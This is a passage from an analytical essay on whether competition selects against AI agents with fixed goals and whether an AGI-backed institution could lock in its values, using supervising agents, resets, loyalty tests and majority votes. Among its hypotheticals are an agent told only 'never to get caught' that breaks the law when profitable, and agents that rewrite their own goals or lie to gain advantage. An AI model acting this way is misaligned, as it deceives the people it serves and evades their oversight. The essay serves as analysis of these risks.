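Over a few decades, a handicap of one percentage point in annual growth hardly matters. Two groups that start out equal would have 43 and 57 percent of the total after 30 years. But if AI made the whole economy grow ten times as fast, the gap in growth rates might also be ten times as wide, and a century would then bring as much selection as a thousand years would at the current pace.

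A group of agents can survive even as its share of total resources shrinks. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2004) distinguishes agents that run out of resources from agents that survive, perhaps in undiminished numbers, as an ever smaller part of the whole. If a group grew by 2 percent a year while its rivals grew by 3 percent, its share would shrink, but after 1,000 years it would be hundreds of millions of times its original size, if there were room for it. There may not be enough room, and once total resources stop growing, a group that loses share also shrinks in absolute terms. Bostrom also doubts that the losing side could keep its rivals from taking its property.

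The calculation assumes that the group can't stop its rivals from growing. A group that starts with 99.9 percent would still have 87 percent after 500 years, so it would have a long time to try.

### Goals that slow growth

Bostrom imagines a future population of uploads, human minds copied into computers. To save effort, some of them hire specialized software to do their arithmetic, choose their words and eventually make their personal decisions. Uploads that do these things themselves are less efficient and gradually lose out to the others, until perhaps no conscious beings are left. In his other scenario, the winners are conscious but do nothing except dull, repetitive work.

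These outcomes would occur only if consciousness or enjoyment reduced output, some agents were willing to give them up, and nobody could restrain those agents. Bostrom aims to undermine the confidence that evolution will keep producing good results, but he doesn't predict that all this will happen.

His argument doesn't depend on whether goals are fixed. An agent whose one unchanging goal was to make more copies of itself would do very well in either scenario. An agent that loved music would do badly, and switching to loving dance wouldn't help.

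The economist Robin Hanson goes further in *On Evolved Values* (2021). Evolution has given people a jumble of habits and desires that led to many descendants in past environments. Hanson argues that an agent that simply wanted more descendants could work out how to have them in any environment, including new ones. He concludes that, with enough further selection, our descendants, biological or artificial, would consciously hold the single value of having more descendants. A strong government wouldn't prevent this, because selection would then favor whoever was best at winning the government's support.

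Hanson mainly assumes that selection continues for long enough. He thinks the only escape is to stop evolution, which would require a government over the whole civilization and would risk slow decay. He also allows that there may be several stable outcomes, including some where pursuing descendants happens to serve other values. He later softened the prediction in *More On Evolved Values*, suggesting that one part of an agent might pursue descendants while the part that deals with others professes values that make a better impression.

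If Hanson is right, selection would eventually produce agents with a fixed goal that few people today would choose. A different goal might survive if the agents that held it had some other competitive advantage. In *the past and future of good and evil*, Hanson argues that an unusual feature of our civilization, such as open inquiry, can last only as part of a cultural package that succeeds overall. Similarly, an honest tax assistant might last if it also had the best software.

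Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, applies natural selection to AI systems more directly. Selection can work without genes on anything that varies, gets copied and differs in how well it spreads, including AI agents. Suppose one company tells its agent never to break the law, and another tells its agent never to get caught. The second agent can do everything the first can, and can also break the law when that looks profitable. Hendrycks expects companies under pressure to copy the more successful agent, and many generations of AI agents to pass within one human generation.

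For competition to eliminate agents whose goals never change, it must be strong enough to overwhelm safety measures, and the extra options open to agents whose goals can change must be an advantage. It is doubtful that extra options are an advantage in some markets. A client may prefer an accountant who is incapable of cheating, since one who would deceive the tax authority might also deceive the client.

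### Changing goals to gain trust

These arguments are about which goals an agent has. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, argue that competition could also penalize an agent for keeping its goals fixed. (A utility function gives a number to every outcome according to how much an agent wants it. The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal.)

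An agent normally has good reason to protect its goals. If it wants paperclips and considers switching to thumbtacks, it will judge the change by how many paperclips would result, and decide against it. But Miller and colleagues point out that an agent may do better, even by its original goal, if others can see that its goals have changed and treat it better as a result.

Suppose Alice could help the agent make 10 million paperclips, in return for a reward that would leave it with 3 million fewer. Once she has helped, rewarding her would only reduce the number of paperclips, so the agent won't do it. Alice foresees this and doesn't help. Now suppose the agent visibly rewrites its goals so that breaking a promise would be worse for it than losing 3 million paperclips. Alice helps, the agent rewards her, and it ends up with 7 million more paperclips than it would have had without her. This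 isn't value drift, because the agent changed its goals deliberately.

The same trick can help in bargaining. If two agents must agree on how to split $100 or get nothing, one that would hate to receive less than $80 can probably get $80. But two agents with that preference would get nothing.

Miller and colleagues then consider what happens under extreme competition, which they define by four conditions:

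- Many agents compete for limited resources that they need to survive.
- An agent that does slightly worse than its peers dies.
- All the agents have the same technology.
- They don't cooperate to limit the competition.

Let p be the weight an agent gives to goals that win favorable treatment from others, and 1 − p the weight it gives to everything else it wants. If a higher p always brings more resources, any agent that keeps p lower dies, so p approaches 1 among the survivors. They might end up with nearly identical goals, or settle into a mix of different ones, for example if aggressive agents beat passive ones but ruin each other.

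An agent with unchangeable goals couldn't raise p and wouldn't survive in such a world. But this result depends mostly on the second condition, which makes even the slightest handicap fatal. In the earlier calculation, a handicap of one point took 690 years to cut a dominant group to half. Most companies today, by contrast, could waste 1 percent of their revenue without going bankrupt.

Miller and colleagues acknowledge that the ability to rewrite goals also has a drawback. If an agent can change what it wants whenever that is useful, others have less reason to trust its reputation. An agent that had always valued keeping its word, and provably couldn't stop, might be a better partner. A paperclip maker with fixed goals could also get Alice's help by leaving her reward with someone they both trust before she starts.

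Repeated goal changes can defeat an agent's original purpose. In another of their examples, a paperclip maximizer and a thumbtack maximizer form an alliance, and each agrees to value both products equally. A powerful third agent then threatens war unless they learn to love thumbtacks and hate paperclips. Under their shared goals, the extra thumbtacks they could make in peace outweigh the loss of every paperclip, so they agree. The paperclip maximizer has made two sensible bargains and now opposes what it originally wanted. Miller and colleagues suggest that it should have accepted later changes only if they also served its original goal. It would then have kept that goal fixed and used it to decide which others to adopt.

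Fixed commitments could also protect less efficient agents in a war. Bostrom suggests that advanced agents might be able to prove that they had permanently joined an alliance. Rival coalitions would then compete to recruit members, and some agents whose goals made them less efficient would join the side that eventually won, which could never abandon them.

### Copying the winner's strategy

In *Why might the future be good?* (2013), the AI researcher Paul Christiano argues that selection favors patience more than any particular values. An agent that wants to fill the universe with happy people has as much reason to gather resources as one that wants to fill it with copies of itself. The first agent can compete for resources now and use them to create happy people later. Animals can't plan like this, so evolution favored drives that led directly to survival and reproduction.

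Suppose two investors start with equal wealth and earn 5 percent a year. One spends 1 percent of her wealth each year on a cause she cares about, so her wealth grows at 4 percent. The other cares about the same cause but waits a century before spending anything on it, and by then has about 2.7 times as much wealth as the first. The patient investor gains more influence even though they have the same values.

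Christiano named a later version of the argument in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). The term comes from game theory. In noughts and crosses, the second player can't have a strategy that always wins, because the first player could make any opening move and then use the same strategy, and an extra mark on the board never hurts. Christiano assumes that whatever an AI system with unwanted goals could do to gain influence over the long-run future, people with similar resources could do something equivalent and gain a similar amount of "flexible influence", which they could later use for any purpose. If so, a group that starts with 99.9 percent of resources keeps about that share.

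He has also proposed separating deliberation from competition. AI systems would earn money for people and defend them while they took their time deciding what they wanted, and people would then tell the systems how to use what they had gained. This works only if the systems stay loyal and can protect people from manipulation while they are deciding. An agent with a fixed goal could do something similar on its own, by competing as its rivals do until it is time to pursue that goal.

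However, some goals can't be postponed until an agent has beaten its rivals. The honest tax assistant can't file false returns while it competes and become honest afterward, because its goal is to file honest returns throughout.

Other goals rule out a useful method, such as lying. Miller and colleagues describe an agent that defends a castle, which is equally likely to be strong or weak. An attacker will destroy a castle it knows is weak, leave a strong one alone, and raid the fields if it can't tell. An agent that never lies will announce that its castle is strong whenever that is true, so the attacker can infer from silence that the castle is weak. If the agent loses 100 when its castle is destroyed and 10 when its fields are raided, its average loss is 50, compared with 10 for a known liar, whose statements reveal nothing. An honest agent could also reduce its loss to 10 by committing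 never to discuss its castle. Ingenuity can therefore reduce the disadvantage a goal creates, though probably not always to zero.

Checking successors can take substantial resources too. An agent that cares about its successors' goals has to test them, while a rival that doesn't care can release its own at once. If testing uses 1 percent of the agent's resources every year, the disadvantage compounds. If the agent instead spends 10 percent once on a method that lets it run every later test without using more resources, the loss doesn't recur. A dominant group's share would fall from 99.90 to 99.89 percent and stay there. The rival also takes a risk, since an untested successor may waste its resources or turn against it.

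Wei Dai, a frequent critic of Christiano's proposals, raised a different problem in the comments on the 2019 essay. Dai argued that people can't copy a strategy that is too subtle for them to understand, and that an AI system that defers to its owner may also defer to the owner's mistakes. Christiano replied that the owner wouldn't have to choose the strategy. The owner would tell the system to make money and keep the owner in control of it, rather than to start a car company. That is a good answer if owners can trust plans they can't follow. If they have to check every step, the checking adds to the work they must keep doing.

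A commenter on the 2013 essay objected that agents with stable values might be too inefficient to survive among other designs. Christiano thought that a rival unable to reason about the future would be weak in the long run, unless it first won an irreversible victory, such as by killing everyone else. But a rival could plan very well without caring what its successors value. *Should we expect the future to be good* disputes all the premises of Christiano's essay, including the claim that people who care about the long run will gain disproportionate influence over it.

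### Do old organizations fail more often?

Human organizations offer a partial test, since many keep the same goals and habits for generations. In 1984, the sociologists Michael Hannan and John Freeman argued in *Structural Inertia and Organizational Change* that competition often favors organizations that are hard to change. Customers and investors want reliable results, which come from routines that are difficult to alter. Hannan and Freeman counted an organization's stated goals among its core features, along with its form of authority, basic technology and marketing strategy. They expected a change in any of these to make an old organization as fragile as a new one.

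A 1993 study by Terry Amburgey, Dawn Kelly and William Barnett supports part of this. Among the 1,011 Finnish newspapers it covered, those that made major changes were more likely to fail soon afterwards, though the added risk faded with time.

The evidence on age itself is mixed. Hannan and Freeman's theory implies that organizations should fail less often as they get older. But in 1994, David Barron, Elizabeth West and Hannan found that older New York City credit unions were more likely to fail than younger ones of the same size. In 2015, Madeleine Daepp and colleagues examined more than 25,000 publicly traded North American companies and found that age made almost no difference to how likely they were to disappear. About half disappeared every decade, often because another company bought them. At that rate, about one in a thousand would last a century.

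None of these studies isolates the effect of fixed goals. An old company may fail because its managers don't understand a new technology, which is a problem of knowledge. Most companies also share the goal of making a profit, and that goal has outlasted many firms while their methods changed. But this goal is close to what markets reward, so its survival doesn't show that a goal which made companies less competitive would last.

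Organizations also can't keep their goals as exactly as software might. Christiano gives the example of a foundation meant to last for generations. It can expand only by hiring people, and they gradually pull its values back toward those of the population it hires from. An AI agent could expand by copying itself, which should give it a better chance of keeping an unusual goal. It should also suffer less from inertia than a company, because it could adopt a rival's method without retraining thousands of employees.

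### When technology changes what a goal costs

A new technology can make a fixed goal a much greater disadvantage than it was before. Suppose a tax assistant's goal includes having a human accountant read every return. This hardly slows the assistant while accountants do most of the work anyway. Once software can prepare a return in seconds, the same goal makes the assistant far slower than its rivals.

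Guive Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, uses the rise of farming as a historical example. Farming produced more food from the same land than hunting and gathering, so farmers became more numerous and usually won fights over territory. Early farmers were also hungrier and sicker than hunter-gatherers, and Assadi doubts that most people would have chosen the change. Hunter-gatherers had to move away, die or take up farming. Those who mainly wanted to feed their families could take it up and still pursue that goal, but those who valued hunting as a way of life had to give up what they wanted.

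Competition appears weaker today. Assadi notes that many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although nuclear power is generally safer and looser rules would probably help their economies. Some constitutions and religious practices have also lasted for centuries without any obvious competitive advantage. One explanation is that technology now changes so quickly that the best-adapted institutions can't spread everywhere before a new technology changes which ones are best.

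A rough calculation shows how much it could matter whether a handicap is permanent. Suppose a new technology arrives every 50 years, and each one is equally likely to give a group's goals an advantage or a handicap of one percentage point of growth a year. Over 1,000 years the effects largely cancel, and the group typically grows or shrinks relative to its rivals by a factor of about 9. With a constant handicap, it would shrink by a factor of 22,000. A group that started with 99.9 percent of the total would typically still have at least 99 percent in the first case, compared with 4 percent in the second.

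Technological progress may eventually slow or stop. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests that the world's values might then stabilize without much effort, if people also stopped dying of old age and could easily give AI systems any goal. The paper also lists the condition that AI systems are equally good at gathering resources whatever their ultimate goals. Assadi expects that a long period without new technology could instead give selection time to work again.

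The two views disagree about whether an agent's goals would still put it at a competitive disadvantage. If they wouldn't, each group keeps its share once technology matures. If they would, agents whose goals never change face the same disadvantage century after century, so even a small one has time to build up.

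## Could an institution keep its AI agents' goals fixed for centuries?

A goal that makes agents less competitive can still last if they have no rivals. *AGI and Lock-in* argues that advanced AI would let a powerful enough institution keep its goals fixed for millions of years. This would be a form of lock-in, in which an important feature of the future, such as the values of those in power, becomes very unlikely to change.

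The argument assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a person. The institution would first store a detailed record of its goals without losing any of it, then build AI agents that faithfully pursue those goals. Finally, if nobody could match its military and economic power, it would use those agents to prevent anyone from overthrowing it.

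A written record leaves a lot out. We can't ask the people who wrote the Bible what they think of gene editing. An institution with AGI could store a whole mind instead, either a human mind copied into a computer or an AI that had spent a long time discussing difficult cases with the founders.

Past regimes often fell when leaders died or soldiers changed sides. AI agents don't age, and agents that share the institution's goal have no reason to rebel. They could also watch everyone else. In 2022, renting chips with roughly the computing power of a human brain cost about $10 an hour. Finnveden and colleagues expect the price to fall so far that an institution could afford one AI observer per person, though they doubt it would need nearly that many.

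They argue only that all this is feasible, not that it is likely. They also acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to reliably give an AI system the intended goals.

In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill restates the argument and adds that the institution wouldn't have to rule the world at first. One country could have AI agents enforce its constitution indefinitely, and two countries could have them enforce a treaty.

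### Storing a goal without errors

Suppose a government stores a model with a trillion weights of 16 bits each, and every stored bit has a one in 100 billion chance of flipping each day. With a single copy, about 160 bits flip daily. The government could instead keep three copies and, once a day, reset each bit to the value found in at least two of them. An error then survives only if two copies of the same bit flip on the same day. For each bit, the daily probability of this is about 3 × (10⁻¹¹)², or 3 × 10⁻²².

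| Copies of each bit | Expected wrong bits after 500 years | Expected wrong bits after a billion years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29 million | 8 trillion (half of them) |
| 3 | 0.0009 | 1,750 |
| 5 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 6 × 10⁻⁸ |

More efficient codes achieve the same reliability with much less extra storage. Redundancy also works for computation if several machines perform each step and pass on the most common result. A computation of w operations then requires a number proportional to w log w, which is a manageable increase even for very long computations.

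The calculation assumes that errors are independent, but an earthquake can destroy every copy in a building. The government would therefore also need to keep copies at distant sites and replace any it lost. Formation Research, a group that studies lock-in, accepts that digital systems could preserve values perfectly in this way. It says nobody has worked explicitly on the idea since *AGI and Lock-in* introduced it.

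However, error correction doesn't stop an AI from changing through normal learning. If clients' complaints teach the tax assistant to stop asking for receipts, three machines that run it on the same complaints will all make the same change to its weights. Since no bit has flipped by accident, the three copies match, and a vote among them confirms the change.

The fine-tuning experiments suggest that today's models don't keep their goals in a separate file that learning never touches, which an institution could protect to keep the goals fixed. Finnveden and colleagues accept that the same might be true of AGI. They therefore propose several safeguards for the institution as a whole, which should work even if individual agents sometimes drift.

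### Checking agents that learn

The simplest safeguard is to restore agents frequently to a state that the institution has tested thoroughly. A tax assistant could start each morning from the same saved copy. (Operators might also reset an agent to restore its ability to learn, but here the purpose is to undo changes in its goals.)

Some jobs require an agent to remember months of work. Other agents that have learned less, and so have had less chance to drift from their original goals, would supervise it. They might not understand every decision, but they could block anything catastrophic. The institution would also keep testing the experienced agent in simulated situations, including some designed to tempt it into disloyalty.

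To settle difficult or important questions, the institution would start a fresh copy of an original judge, a stored mind that understands the institution's goals. MacAskill compares this to asking the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton what the US Constitution means, instead of relying on the Supreme Court.

The other agents could work without a perfect understanding of the goals, as long as they wanted to do what the judge would say and asked when they were unsure. This also makes them easier to test, because the institution can compare their predictions of the judge's answers with the answers the judge actually gives. A single judge could be wrong about everything at once, though, so *AGI and Lock-in* suggests using several and settling their disagreements before anyone acts on a ruling.

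Majority votes would deal with random drift. If each of 11 agents independently has a 10 percent chance of drifting during a task, the chance that at least six drift is about 0.03 percent.

### The same question after 5, 50 and 500 years

A restored judge has learned nothing since the institution saved it, so it hasn't drifted, but its knowledge becomes outdated like that of any other frozen model. If 1 percent of its still-current knowledge becomes outdated each year, 5 percent of what it originally knew is outdated after 5 years, 39 percent after 50 and 99 percent after 500.

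Suppose a republic freezes its AI judge in 2050 with the single fixed goal that citizens choose their government in free elections. The judge later has to decide whether a citizen may let an AI agent vote on her behalf.

Suppose that in 2055 a voter tells her AI agent which party she supports, and it fills in her ballot. The judge already has the concepts of an agent and a party, so a two-page briefing is enough. The judge allows the practice as long as the voter can check the ballot first. A briefing written by someone else would probably have led to the same ruling.

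By 2100, most citizens have had the same agent since childhood. The agents predict their owners' opinions and vote on a hundred local questions a week, usually without anyone checking. The judge now needs a few hundred pages on how the predictions work and how often they are wrong. An accurate briefing might begin with the fact that the agents' votes match their owners' considered opinions 98 percent of the time, or with the fact that most citizens can't name anything they voted for last year. The judge could easily allow the practice after reading the first version and ban it after reading the second.

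By 2550, many citizens have merged with their agents, and some split into several copies for a few months and then recombine, so the boundary between voter and agent that the question assumes no longer exists. The judge would need years of education to understand how these people live and what they want. Afterwards it would know most of what the agents it checks know, and it would have learned this from the society it has to judge. If the republic skips the education, the judge may find no person holding a ballot and rule that elections ended centuries ago.

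A long briefing therefore strongly influences the verdict, while a short one leaves out more of the information the judge lacks. Today's models have versions of both problems. Their answers about German law depended heavily on which statutes they were given, and small models sometimes gave old Vietnamese addresses even when they were given the new ones.

Finnveden and colleagues would reduce the influence of any one briefing by giving different briefings to many copies of the judge, letting some copies advise on what others should read, and having them debate. In 2100, this would usefully show that the ruling depends on the briefing, even if it doesn't settle who is right. It would help less in 2550, when every possible teacher comes from the same society.

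The republic could instead save a new judge every ten years, after the previous one had approved it. Each judge would then need only a short briefing. But 500 years would require 50 handovers, and if each had a 1 percent chance of introducing a lasting change, the chance of at least one would be 39 percent. The original judge could check the latest one, but it would first need the long education that this arrangement was meant to avoid.

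Formation Research wants to make harmful lock-in less stable and proposes, among other measures, building regular restarts into powerful AI systems. A restarted system would return to earlier goals that no longer fit the world, and this mismatch might weaken its control.

### Flaws that every copy shares

Copies of one judge have the same weaknesses. If there is a 1 percent chance that the judge will be misled by an argument because of a blind spot, the chance of a wrong ruling can't fall below 1 percent, whether the republic consults 11 copies or 11 million.

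In 2100, for example, someone might present a long proof that the agents' predictions represent citizens better than the citizens' own votes do. If the proof contains a kind of error the judge can't detect, every fresh copy will accept the proof. Their goal will still be free elections, but they will be wrong about what free elections require. This could happen even if the republic had no enemies. Agents that search through thousands of proposals for one the judge will approve are likely to find some that it approves by mistake.

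The republic could have people and judges with different designs review each important ruling. That should catch many errors, especially if the reviewers have plenty of time and are willing to change their minds. But if they disagree with the original judge, the republic has to decide whether they have found a mistake or have different values.

Accurate summaries can also mislead, as in the example of the doctor from 1800. Finnveden and colleagues suggest defining a faithful summary strictly, or having the less-informed agents reject a decision only when they are very sure it is wrong. The second rule protects good decisions, but it could also allow slow drift, because each small step might look tolerable. The agents who know enough to write the summaries have also learned the most, so they are the most likely to have drifted.

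### Halting change

If some argument keeps turning judges against the original goal, a cautious institution could prevent its agents from encountering it. *AGI and Lock-in* describes using weak AI systems to recognize such arguments and keep them from reaching the other systems. An institution could also give up philosophy altogether and, if it had enough power, stop everyone else from pursuing it. Even contradictory values could survive if nobody examined them.

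The most extreme option is to halt technological and social change as well. If the world stayed as it was in 2050, a judge from 2050 would remain up to date.

Stagnation would do enormous harm. People would go on dying of diseases that medicine could have learned to cure, and moral mistakes would last as long as the institution did. A government that had ended moral argument in 1850 might still deny women the vote. Stagnation could also destroy the institution itself. Changes in the sun will make Earth uninhabitable for complex life in one to two billion years, and a society that stopped developing too early couldn't leave.

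Halting only philosophy would sacrifice less progress but be harder to sustain. Finnveden and colleagues think technological progress alone is unlikely to cause value drift. They may be right, but new technology can still raise questions that the old values don't settle. In the voting example, technology changed what a voter was, so the judge had to decide what an election required, even though nobody had set out to rethink democracy.

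In *Will World Government Rot?*, Robin Hanson raises another problem. Large software systems become harder to change as they age, because each modification makes their parts depend more on one another, and eventually someone replaces them. Hanson thinks laws, companies and empires decay in similar ways. Reform can help for a while, as when the emperor Justinian simplified Roman law, but a world government would have no competitor ready to replace it. A completely static society might avoid much of this decay because it would have little to adapt to, but one that kept developing new technology while protecting its old values would have to keep modifying itself.

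Hanson also doubts that immortality would keep an agent's values stable. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), a review of an earlier book by MacAskill, he points out that companies, cities and nations can last indefinitely and still change their values, and that software is immortal but decays. This is a good objection to relying on immortality alone, but the restored judge is meant to deal with it. An archived program doesn't change, but it becomes less useful as the hardware and software around it change. Software decay is therefore better evidence that a judge would age than that its values would drift.

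### How long could it last?

Finnveden and colleagues consider the arguments about storing goals and preventing disruption solid. They are less certain that an institution could give agents the right goals and keep them from drifting. They know of no convincing objection to complete stability but can't rule out every source of drift.

They are most confident that a stable society could last for millions of years on Earth, because it could choose to stagnate. To last a trillion years, it would have to travel to other stars, and it might meet a stronger alien civilization. Setting aliens aside, they think a trillion-year stable society is more likely than not to be possible, and they consider a probability of at least 20 percent fairly well supported. These estimates are about whether such a society would be feasible once AGI exists, and the chance that anyone will build one could be much lower.

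To have even odds of lasting a million years, an institution needs a yearly chance of failure below about one in 1.4 million. No test could confirm such a low risk in advance.

An institution wouldn't have to be reliable enough to last centuries from the beginning. MacAskill describes a "lock-in escape velocity", at which leaders who are secure for 10 years use that time to secure the next 20, then the next 40, and so on. Six such stages cover 630 years. If each has a 95 percent chance of success, the chance of completing all six is about 74 percent. If the leaders could never secure more than 10 years at a time, they would need 63 stages, and the chance would fall to 4 percent. The result therefore depends heavily on whether each stage lasts twice as long as the one before, and nobody has shown that it would.

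MacAskill expects events this century to remove about a third of the variance in how good the long-run future could be. He attributes most of that reduction to causes other than human extinction or AI takeover. Forethought presents this as his own view, and it doesn't come from a formal model.

### The ethics of resetting minds

*AGI and Lock-in* acknowledges that using frequent resets and some of the tests on human minds would raise severe ethical problems. AI systems may matter morally too. If the republic had ten copies of its judge consider each of 1,000 cases a year, it would start and erase five million minds in 500 years. If the judge were a copy of a human mind, each copy would wake to find everyone it had known dead, consider one case and then be erased.

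Finnveden and colleagues reply that AI minds could be very different from ours, and that it may be possible to design AIs that resets don't harm. That might work for an AI judge, but it doesn't help a copied human. They also point out that unscrupulous people could build such an institution anyway, so it is worth knowing whether one would work.

Both replies are reasonable, but they leave a problem for institutions with better values. A dictatorship could use all of these safeguards, while a republic whose fixed goals included treating all minds well might have to give up some of them.
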